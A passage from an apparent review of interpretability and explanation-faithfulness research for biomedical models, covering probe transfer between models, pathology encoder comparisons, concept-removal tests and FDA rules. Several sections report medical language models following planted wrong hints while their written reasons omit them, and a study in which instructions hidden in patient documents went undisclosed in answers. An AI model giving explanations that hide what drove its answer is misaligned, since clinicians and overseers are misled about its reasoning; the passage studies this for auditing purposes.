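where I is the identity matrix. The prompts need no labels, and the two models' activations can have different lengths.

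Many interpretability tools are differences between two averages. A sentiment probe, for example, can be the average activation for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones. If d is such a direction in the source model, multiplying it by the learned matrix W gives the direction for the target model, dW. In the earlier example of two models whose embeddings differ only by a rotation, W would be that rotation, and the probe would work as well on the target model as on the source.

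Armstrong and colleagues measured performance on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. To build a correctness direction, they took 50 questions with known answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences across the questions. The tool picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The baseline is the model's ordinary choice, the answer with the highest average probability per token.

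They report recovery, the share of the target's own improvement that the carried tool achieves:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline)

where "native" is the score of a tool built on the target itself. For example, the model Qwen2.5-7B scores 52% on ARC without a tool and 78% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction scored 74%, recovery would be

(74 − 52) / (78 − 52) = 22/26 ≈ 85%

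Recovery can be negative. A tool that chose among four answers at random would score about 25%, giving (25 − 52)/26, or −104%.

The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
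| The same, plus similar tasks from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same nine subjects, plus unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Random source-model directions transferred with the ordinary map did no better than chance on sentiment and recovered −149% and −3% on the two tests, so the map alone does not explain the success. A direction that makes chat models refuse requests also transferred well with suitable prompts.

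Recovery on ARC was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. This is because the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, while the map was trained on questions alone. The map's training data needs to include the kind of activation the tool uses, not just text on the right subject.

The ARC results were also the least certain. With task prompts, the 95% interval for recovery was 66% to 101%. The two smallest source models recovered from −25% to 89%, depending on the target, while all the larger ones recovered at least 86%. Transfer needed suitable prompts even between related models. When the transfer was from four base models to their instruction-tuned versions, ARC recovery was 44% with ordinary questions and 80% with task prompts added. Those tests also used a map, so they do not show how well the original tool would have worked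 unchanged.

### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage, which is how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's training data vary. If the training activations have a total squared variation of s along one of their main axes, ridge regression keeps a share

s / (s + λ)

of any tool component along that axis. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% if s is 99, and nothing if s is zero.

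Suppose a tool has components (0.6, 0.8), and the training data give an s of 99 along the first axis and zero along the second. The part of the tool that survives the transfer is (0.594, 0). The coverage score c is the length of the surviving part divided by the length of the original, here 0.594. The transferred tool points about 53 degrees away from the correct direction. If the auditor adds prompts that vary as much along the second axis as the existing data do along the first, the surviving part becomes (0.594, 0.792), which raises coverage to 0.99 and makes the direction exactly right.

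The example assumes that the second model's activations match the first's. More generally, if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus random noise, the expected angle θ between the carried and native tools obeys

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1. It is large when the relation between the two models shrinks the tool's direction much more than others. In the example κ is 1, so the limit is 0.804, and the true value of sin θ is 0.8. But with κ = 3 and c = 0.93 the limit is 1.1, which rules nothing out because a sine never exceeds 1. An auditor without a native tool generally cannot know κ.

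Computing the score requires no labels from the target. Across thousands of runs with different pairs, maps and samples, its rank correlation with performance was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. However, tools with similar scores can differ widely in recovery. With ordinary questions, average coverage was 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% and 77%. The score seems best suited to comparing sets of training data for one tool. It mostly failed to show which of two source models would work better with a given set.

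A second measure that helps with that choice is how much the target model's next-word predictions change when translated activations are inserted into it. Armstrong and colleagues found that smaller changes went with higher recovery, with correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

Coverage may also explain why some of the same researchers had earlier found that maps fitted on one subject failed on another. In the new study, maps trained on a single subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject, but −1.94 on the other eight subjects. A negative value means the translation was worse than always predicting the average activation. One map trained on all nine subjects averaged 0.47, but a map trained on eight still scored −0.62 on the ninth. Adding the missing subject removed the failure, which fits the coverage explanation well. The result also means that varied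 training data does not protect against a new kind of input.

Syed (2026), whom Armstrong and colleagues cite, reports another contrary result. Syed mapped a direction linked to misaligned behaviour from one model family to another and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, random controls did far worse than the transferred tools, but they did not repeat Syed's experiment, so it is unclear whether better coverage would have changed Syed's result.

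### When a carried tool saves work

If an auditor can label examples for the target model, building a new tool may be easier than transferring one. On ARC, a direction transferred using 200 unlabelled questions recovered 88%, while one built from 25 labelled questions on the target recovered 86%. Transfer had a clearer benefit when there was very little data. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

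Because labels describe the inputs rather than the model, an auditor who still has the labelled examples used to build the first tool can run them through the second model and build a new tool for it. Transferring the tool makes most sense when those examples are unavailable. For example, a hospital that used confidential, labelled slides to build a probe for Virchow2 could share the probe, which is a list of numbers, without sharing the slides. A second hospital that uses UNI could then run both encoders on its own unlabelled slides, fit a map between their embeddings, and use it to adapt the probe to UNI.

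Armstrong and colleagues studied only language models, so they did not test whether this would work in pathology. They also did not try sparse autoencoder features, and they used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to change a model's output.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models together instead of transferring a finished one between models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary trained this way for three general image encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT).

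Each model i has its own encoder weights Wᵢ, constants bᵢ and table of feature directions Dᵢ, but all three share one list of feature strengths, f. For an activation xᵢ from model i,

f = TopK(Wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

and the reconstruction for any model j is

x̂ⱼ = f Dⱼ

At each training step, the computer picks one model at random, computes f from its activations, and adds up the errors in reconstructing all three models' activations for the same images. Feature 500 therefore has to be useful for all three models, so an auditor can name it once and use that name for all three. Training a dictionary of 6,144 features took about three days on one GPU.

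The dictionary could predict each model's activations from another's better than a constant average would, so the models share some information. To see whether they shared individual features, Thasarathan and colleagues first measured how evenly each feature's activations were spread across the three models, using an entropy score from 0 (active in only one model) to 1 (equally active in all three). A feature that became active 100 times in each model would score 1, while one that became active 100 times in two models and never in the third would score log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and another cluster scored around 0.6, as expected for features belonging mainly to two models.

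Equal counts could still come from different images, so a stricter measure is how often a feature is active in all three models on the same piece of an image. On average, this was true of only 27% of a feature's activations in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT. For the 100 or so most important features, the share was 50% to 80%. Some features were specific to one model, such as DINOv2's features for perspective and depth.

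Thasarathan and colleagues found that a feature's number of shared activations correlated with its contribution to the reconstruction (r = 0.63), and concluded that the most important features are also the most universal. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because a feature that is active on many images tends to have both more shared activations and a larger average contribution.

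They also trained a separate autoencoder for each model. Between 23% and 38% of the universal features had a close match among the separate ones, and they interpret this low overlap as a sign that joint training finds new concepts. But Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% overlap between two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same language model. Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of new concepts, although the two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they used different tests for a match.

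A universal dictionary would suit a laboratory that uses several pathology encoders, since all of them can process the same tiles. The laboratory would still need to run ablations, and to add a new encoder, it would have to train at least the weights that connect that encoder to the dictionary.

### Comparing pathology encoders in MOSAIC

*MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) provides the most direct biomedical evidence. It compares 12 encoders for tissue patches and 6 for whole slides, using 4,331 slides of breast, lung and colon cancer from two public collections, TCGA and CPTAC.

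They began by measuring how similarly the encoders arrange the same images. Their main measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y are two encoders' embeddings of the same images, with the averages subtracted,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

An equivalent way to calculate CKA is to make a table for each encoder of how similar each image is to every other, and compare the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. Rotating an embedding leaves its table unchanged, so two encoders that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1, even though a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A high CKA is therefore a good reason to try fitting a map between the encoders, but it doesn't show that a tool will work without one.

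Chanda and Madiraju used six other measures as well. The table gives their results for two pairs of slide encoders on CPTAC.

| Measure | What it compares | CHIEF and GigaPath | Feather and PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between images | 0.810 | 0.549 |
| Kernel CKA | The same, allowing for curved relationships | 0.829 | 0.645 |
| Cosine RSA | The ranking of image pairs by similarity | 0.803 | 0.597 |
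| Distance correlation | Distances between images | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| Procrustes | The match after the best rotation and scaling | 0.799 | 0.660 |
| SVCCA | Correlation between each encoder's main directions | 0.787 | 0.601 |
| PWCCA | The same, weighted by each direction's importance | 0.813 | 0.905 |

CHIEF and GigaPath are well ahead on six measures, but PWCCA reverses the order. Chanda and Madiraju rely less on the last two measures because there are few slides relative to embedding length, which is also why PWCCA often reached exactly 1.000 within a single cancer type, even for very different encoders.

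The ranking also depends on which slides are used. Feather and TITAN were the most similar pair on TCGA by linear CKA, at 0.816, compared with 0.658 on CPTAC. Both models take their input from the same patch encoder, CONCH v1.5, which may explain some of their similarity.

Similarity between patch encoders, measured by CKA, fell as magnification rose. For five encoders tested at all three magnifications, average CKA on CPTAC fell from 0.609 at 5× to 0.553 at 20×. The encoders' representations thus seem more similar for the general layout of tissue than for the details of cells. In a second group, average CKA fell from 0.555 to 0.520 for the three pairs measured throughout. Including Virchow, which was added to that group only at 20×, lowers the 20× average to 0.498.

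Encoders trained with the same kind of objective tended to be more similar than encoders with the same architecture. Virchow and Virchow2 share an architecture, yet their similarity (CKA) at 20× on CPTAC was 0.318, the lowest of the six pairs in their group. CONCH and CONCH v1.5 scored above 0.83 at every magnification. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a new version of an encoder resembles the old one, even if they have similar names and designs.

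### Translating embeddings between pathology encoders

Chanda and Madiraju then tried to map the patch encoders into a common space of 64 numbers per patch. They compared five methods:

- Generalised Procrustes alignment shortens each embedding to 64 numbers, then rotates and scales the results to match.
- Joint principal component analysis finds the 64 main axes of all the embeddings combined and fits a ridge map to them from each encoder.
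- Generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) looks for 64 numbers that a linear map from every encoder can predict as closely as possible.
- Multiset canonical correlation analysis chooses the linear maps that make the encoders' outputs correlate most strongly, pair by pair.
- A shared autoencoder uses small neural networks to pursue both agreement between encoders and accurate reconstruction.

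To test the result, they took a patch's mapped embedding from one encoder and looked for the same patch among 5,000 mapped embeddings from another. Without alignment, the closest match was correct about as often as a random guess, which is once in 5,000 tries. It was correct 99.7% of the time with GCCA and 60.4% with Procrustes. However, Procrustes preserved more of each encoder's own structure, keeping 74% of each patch's nearest neighbours.

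These aims conflict because GCCA favours information that all the encoders share. Information that only one encoder carries is hard to predict from the others, so it tends to be lost. Finding the same patch is also a limited test of medical content, because stain colour and scanner differences, which encoders record too, could help identify a patch.

The closest they came to tool transfer was translating one encoder's embedding of a patch into the 64 numbers, then translating those into another encoder's full embedding. They compared the result with the second encoder's real embedding of that patch. To estimate how close a match was possible, they also translated each encoder's embeddings into the 64 numbers and back.

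| Measure | Translated to another encoder | Returned to the same encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the real embedding | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| R² | 0.393 | 0.563 |
| Correct patch found first | 47.0% | 80.7% |

Much of the information is lost in the 64 numbers, since even mapping from an encoder to these numbers and back to the same encoder leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. A direct map between two encoders would avoid that bottleneck. Translation into Virchow was also consistently easier than translation into H-optimus-0. CKA cannot show this difference because it gives the same value in both directions.

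An R² of 0.393 may be high enough for a useful tool. Armstrong and colleagues' map trained on all nine subjects had an average R² of only 0.38 at the depth where they used their correctness and sentiment tools, and those tools transferred well once the map had suitable data. A probe needs only one direction, which a translation can preserve while losing most of the variance, or lose while preserving most of it.

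Chanda and Madiraju also trained new classifiers on the 64-number GCCA embeddings and compared them with classifiers trained on the best single encoder. The two performed almost equally well at distinguishing subtypes of lung and breast cancer, with AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.97. Results for predicting mutations were mixed. With the GCCA embeddings, the AUC rose from about 0.55 to 0.63 for GATA3 in breast cancer but fell for TP53 in lung and colon cancer. This suggests alignment preserves visible differences in tissue better than subtle molecular signs, so a probe for tumour tissue would be a better candidate for transfer than a probe for a mutation.

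### The biomedical tests still missing

One question in *MOSAIC* is whether a predictor trained with one encoder can work with another without retraining. But the transfer test it describes compares embeddings rather than diagnoses, and it translates only between encoders that use the same grid of patches. Virchow2 and UNI2 take patches of different sizes and are in separate groups, so the test does not cover transfer between them.

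None of the four papers transfers a diagnostic probe from one biomedical encoder to another and measures its accuracy on patients' samples. None transfers a sparse autoencoder feature between separately trained biomedical models and then ablates it, or tests maps between single-cell, protein or chromatin models. Single-cell models would be a convenient place to start, because scGPT and Geneformer can both process the same cells.

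A good first test in pathology would use tissue folds, whose influence Kim and colleagues removed from a classifier built on Virchow2. Researchers could build a probe that detects folds in Virchow2's embeddings, fit a map from those embeddings to UNI2's using unlabelled tiles centred on the same points of tissue, and transfer the probe through the map. They would then compare the transferred probe with UNI2's own fold probe, with random directions sent through the same map, and with probes built from 10, 25 or 50 labelled tiles. If the transfer works, removing the transferred direction from UNI2's embeddings should also correct a UNI2 classifier that relies on folds.

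The map would need to be fitted on tiles that vary in the feature being probed. If laboratory staff had discarded folded tissue beforehand, the training data would hardly vary along the fold direction, and the map would shrink the probe to almost nothing. The probe would then detect no folds in UNI2's embeddings, even if UNI2 represented them clearly. The same would happen to a scanner probe if the map were fitted on slides from a single scanner. An auditor could easily mistake either result for evidence that the second encoder is free of the shortcut, so a negative result from a transferred tool is weak evidence until the auditor has checked that the tiles varied in the relevant feature.

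## Do the written explanations of medical language models show why they answered?

A medical language model can give its reasons in words, so a doctor can read them without a probe or a feature dictionary. But the model produces reasons the same way it produces answers, by predicting each token from the text before it. It can learn from medical texts to write convincing reasons whether or not they affect its answer. Only reasons written before the answer could have affected it, and even then the model might have given the same answer without them.

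*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models with those of an expert panel. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning always differed by less than 3 points. This doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does, because a model could pick a diagnosis by pattern-matching and then write the textbook justification for it. Both scores would then be high when the diagnosis was right and low when it was wrong. To learn whether the written reasons affect the answer, an auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

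### Testing the reasons from outside

One test is to delete a cited finding from the case and ask again, as in the earlier example of the penicillin allergy.

The auditor can also leave the case unchanged and edit the model's reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) describes a test by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short and made the model answer early. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after ten, the last nine sentences were probably unnecessary. Inserting a mistake, such as "oxygen is normal" for a patient with low oxygen, gives a less clear result. The correct value is still in the case, so an unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored its reasoning or that it corrected the mistake.

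Paraphrasing a case changes its wording but not the clinical findings. If the model's answer changes, as MedGemma's sometimes did when Sadanandan and Behzadan reworded questions, the medical reasons it gives cannot fully explain its answer.

Finally, the auditor can add a misleading hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to 13% to 26%.

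Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. These results are convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answers. But a blunt hint from the user is unlike a subtle cue in a patient's chart, and the prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning.

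Researchers also disagree about what such an omission proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation might accurately describe some influences on the answer but leave out others, including the shortcut an auditor is looking for.

A hint test is informative only if the hint affects the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. The models then wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but this pattern had little influence to report.

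### Removing one cited finding at a time

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. The models included MedGemma, GPT-4o-mini and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model with 8 billion weights. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question, asked again and calculated

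score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

Bolla and colleagues report an average score of 0.233, meaning that 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, although the figures in their tables imply 25.0%. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, a difference they call a correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

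Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test. They asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But in their printed example, after "recurrent bacterial infections" is blanked out, the next sentence still includes the child's several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so there is little reason to expect the answer to change.

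They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they changed right answers to wrong, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had far more right answers than wrong ones, 92 compared with 8. Removals changed 5% of the right answers to wrong, or about 4.6, and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about 2.5. This net loss matches the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. Accuracy also fell for the other two models.

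### Why a finding can matter and still score zero

Suppose that fever, cough, low oxygen and an X-ray finding each add 1 point to a model's score for pneumonia, and that the next most likely diagnosis has 1.5 points. Pneumonia leads by 4 to 1.5. Removing any one finding leaves it ahead by 3 to 1.5, so the answer never changes and Bolla and colleagues' measure is zero, even though the model used all four findings equally. Ablating attention heads one at a time causes the same problem when the heads duplicate each other.

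Now suppose the model wrongly diagnoses heart failure in another patient because of two findings worth 1 point each, while the correct diagnosis has 1.5 points. Removing either finding leaves heart failure with 1 point, so the answer changes both times and the score is 1. The model used its cited findings in the same way for both patients. The scores differ because the model's chosen diagnosis had a large lead for the first patient and a lead of only half a point for the second.

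This could produce the gap between correct and incorrect answers without any shortcuts. Models tend to be right when many findings point to the same diagnosis and wrong when the evidence is more evenly balanced. Bolla and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they ranked questions by how often the six models answered them correctly, scores were higher on harder questions. For MiniMax-M2.5, the average score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones.

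A shortcut could produce the same pattern, because a model that recognises the case from a phrase it doesn't cite will keep its answer when any of the cited findings is removed. Removing findings in groups can help distinguish the two explanations. In the pneumonia example, the answer stays the same when any two findings are removed but changes when any three are. If the model had relied only on the uncited phrase, it would have kept its answer even with all four removed.

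Five cited concepts can form 31 groups, counting single concepts. Testing every group for six models and 150 questions would take 27,900 queries, compared with 4,500 for single removals. Removing concepts in order of their stated importance until the answer changes would take fewer queries than testing every group. The auditor should also remove equally large groups of uncited findings, because deleting most of a case might change the answer whatever the model relied on.

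Both research groups acknowledge the problem. Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues as a limitation and recommend removing several concepts at once. Afolabi and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how much the stated reasons influence the answers.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the removed concept

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives one answer in 90% of runs and another in 10%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Researchers running a removal test should therefore also repeat the original question as a control. Bolla and colleagues report no such control for their score, but did measure how often paraphrasing the question changed the answer.

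| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-weight version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| Average | 25.0% | 22.5% |

On average, removing a concept changed the answer only slightly more often than rewording the question did. Removal had a clearly larger effect than rewording for DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, but not for the other three models. Rewording is an imperfect control because GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases and may have dropped details. In one published excerpt, the paraphrase seems to replace a small jaw and a cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and the answer changed.

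Random variation could also help explain why incorrect answers scored higher, because an unstable answer is more likely to change after any removal, even of something irrelevant. Models that gave less consistent answers to a question over ten runs tended to have higher scores on it (the correlation between consistency and score was −0.466). Bolla and colleagues instead conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of faithfulness.

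Their worked example raises a more basic problem. GPT-4o-mini was asked what else doctors would probably find in a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It chose low parathyroid hormone, citing the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Bolla and colleagues count the last two among the three concepts whose removal changed the answer, giving a score of 3/5.

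The printed case contains neither "DiGeorge syndrome", the diagnosis the model inferred, nor "hypoparathyroidism", another name for the answer it chose. It is a summary, so the full question might contain them, but an exam question would not normally give away the diagnosis. If the terms weren't there, the researchers had nothing to remove, and the answers changed for some other reason, such as random variation. Leaving these two terms out would lower the score to 1/3. If the researchers instead deleted the answer option "Low PTH", the answer had to change, whatever the model's reasons were.

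Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with each other and found that pairs agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. This overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 11%, so the average pair shared less than one concept per question.

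The low overlap between two models' concept lists may not mean that they reach the same answer for different reasons. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, about as much as the lists of two different models. GPT-4o-mini's concept lists overlapped by about 13% from run to run, even though its full explanations were very similar, with an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1. A likely reason is that the comparison treats "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" as different concepts even when they refer to the same finding.

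### Testing the cited evidence together

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, tested the evidence a model cited, one item at a time and in groups. Their system, Cedar, uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the first 18 months of a young diabetes patient's records and predict problems such as high blood pressure at 24 months. It also lists the values it cites as evidence for each prediction.

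Palacios and colleagues first checked the values against the patients' charts, and only 4 of 70,246 did not match. They counted a value as a match if it was within 0.5 or 5% of the chart value, whichever was larger, so the check could miss some important errors. For example, an HbA1c (a blood sugar measure) of 6.8% would match a true value of 7.2%, even though the treatment target is below 7%.

They then tested whether the predictions depended on the cited values, using 110 patient records. Sufficiency measures how well the cited values reproduce the prediction on their own. If p_all is the probability from the full record and p_cited is the probability after hiding everything else,

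sufficiency = 1 − |p_all − p_cited|

The average score was 0.95, so hiding the uncited values moved the probability by only 0.05. But Cedar cited about 29 values per record for type 2 diabetes, and a system that cited the whole record would score a perfect 1. Keeping 29 randomly chosen values instead would show how much of the score came from the number of values cited.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the cited evidence. Researchers usually calculate it by removing all of that evidence at once. Palacios and colleagues instead removed one value at a time and counted how often the probability changed by at least 0.10. This happened for 8% of cited values in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1. On their own, these figures would suggest that most of the cited evidence had little effect on the predictions.

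Simultaneously hiding the ten values Cedar ranked as most important changed the probability by 0.32 on average, while hiding ten random values changed it by 0.065. The cited values therefore had a large combined effect that removing them one at a time mostly missed. There could be a similar effect that Bolla and colleagues' low scores don't show.

This shows that the values Cedar lists influence its prediction, but not that its written reasoning about them does. Cedar writes its probability first, then the list, then the reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have produced the initial probability. A later check reviews the cited values and may revise the probability.

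Palacios and colleagues also gave two specialists only the values Cedar cited and its reasoning for 63 cases, without its prediction. The specialists reached Cedar's prediction in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases. Cedar was wrong in 31 of the 63 cases, and at least one specialist made the same mistake in 29 of those, including 24 where both did. Cedar's explanations were easy to follow, but they did not help the specialists notice its errors. Specialists with access to the full record might have noticed more of them.

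### Comparing the reasons with the model's activations

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the scoring guides and benchmarks that researchers use to judge clinical reasoning. It points out that a scoring guide can check what an explanation says, but not whether the explanation caused the answer. The review found only one clinical study that tested this by removing evidence, by Afolabi and colleagues. It describes that study as removing reasoning steps, but the study's printed prompts show that text was removed from the question. The study therefore tested whether the answer depended on the cited finding, not on the written reasoning step.

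Jiang and colleagues found no clinical work that tested a model's internal representations against its stated reasoning, but their search was not exhaustive. One person screened the sources without keeping a complete search log, and the review does not cite Bolla and colleagues. The gap is still important because tests on activations could help where tests on text are ambiguous. For example, an auditor could train a probe to predict the final diagnosis from activations recorded before the model writes any reasons. If the probe succeeds, the diagnosis may already be fixed at that point. The auditor could then edit the reasons to see whether the diagnosis changes.

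*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes before and after the written reasoning in this way, but outside medicine. In a later clinical study, *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated the activations of two language models into text and compared that text with the models' answers. The translated text often revealed instructions hidden in a patient's documents that the answers did not disclose. The study did not test whether a model's written reasoning caused its answer, so that question remains open.

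### Moving the decision into explicit rules

Another approach is to stop relying on the language model to make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, ordinary software that applies the rules of logic, then determines whether the patient qualifies.

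For example, a trial's requirements might become

eligible = stage IV cancer AND kidney function of at least 45 AND not pregnant

Suppose the patient has stage III cancer and a kidney function of 60, and the record does not mention pregnancy. If the hospital's policy is to treat unmentioned conditions as absent, VERDICT records "not pregnant" as an assumption. The solver rejects the patient and finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision, here progression to stage IV. A doctor can see the reason for the rejection and the assumption about pregnancy.

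The developers tested whether ordinary language-model systems gave equally reliable reasons. They edited records so that the stated reasons for rejecting a patient no longer applied, then reran the systems. Depending on the system, only 26.6% to 65.0% of the decisions changed. A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, and a system could also fail this test by stating only one of several real reasons. But when the developers told one system to list every change needed for eligibility, still only 57.7% of its decisions changed.

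With VERDICT, making the change stated in the explanation always reverses the decision, because the solver calculates both from the same statements. This guarantee covers only the case as the language model translated it. If the model misreads the patient's kidney function, the solver will give a valid explanation for the wrong decision. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks have a similar weakness when their concept scores are wrong. VERDICT also uses a language model to turn the solver's result into readable text, which could introduce more mistakes.

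On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark's labels 59 times when it used GPT-5-mini. The developers traced each disagreement:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT and the benchmark treated missing information differently | 31 |
| The benchmark's labels used a looser standard than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The language model mistranslated the text | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced practical requirements that a chart cannot settle | 3 |
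| The trial description was incomplete | 1 |

The largest group of disagreements is easier to deal with than a hidden error in a language model, because a hospital could change its policy on missing information and rerun the solver. The mistranslations are more worrying because a doctor can only notice them by comparing the logical statements with the original text. They might also be more common in practice, since the test used synthetic patient records, which are tidier than real ones.

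VERDICT suits trial matching because each trial already has written eligibility criteria. Diagnosing pneumonia, however, often requires weighing findings for which no complete set of rules exists. Developers would have to write the rules themselves or let a language model supply them, and the solver could not check whether those rules were medically correct.

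## What would an audit have to show before a model is used on patients?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want developers to describe their models and show how well they perform, but they do not generally ask which internal features a diagnosis depends on. A model could therefore meet its legal requirements and still rely on a shortcut. A careful audit of the model's activations would not supply the clinical evidence that regulators ask for.

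### The rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but the law exempts some tools that advise doctors. Under FDA guidance (2026), the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, including pathology images, or genetic sequences. A tumour detector built on Virchow2 is therefore a device. A diagnostic tool built on scGPT would probably be one too, because its measurements of gene activity come from a sequencing machine.

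A language model that reads a patient's chart and offers the doctor several treatments might be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One legal condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by providing a plain-language account of the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. Tools for urgent decisions fail the condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

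These recommendations do not include any test of the model's activations. A developer might try to meet them partly by having the model write out its reasons, but a doctor may find those reasons convincing even if the model's answer did not depend on them.

If the software is a device, the developer has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The agency published draft guidance in January 2025 on what developers of AI devices should submit. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

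In the draft, the FDA notes that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations that do not reflect a plausible biological mechanism, which is the problem interpretability audits address. To control the resulting bias, the FDA recommends representative data, separate results for patient subgroups, and monitoring after release.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft also encourages developers to describe the model and the logic behind it. Another law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists the model's architecture, development data, performance and known limitations among the items a device's labelling should cover. A developer could supply all of these without knowing whether the model responds to tissue folds. However, the FDA can request further information during its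 review, so it could ask for an ablation if it saw a reason to.

The rules for generative AI, such as language models that write answers, are less settled. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to collect views on how to regulate such devices, and Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance.

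Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to test these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Developers would first test the device's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm its performance under real or realistic clinical conditions. Both stages examine the device's behaviour from outside.

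The paper also recognises that many devices will use another company's foundation model, about which the device maker may know little. One of the 26 discussion questions described in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) concerns a possible remedy, a device master file for the foundation model. Suppliers already use master files to give the FDA confidential details without disclosing them to the device maker. A master file could help the FDA examine a foundation model, but it would not give hospitals any more access.

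### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

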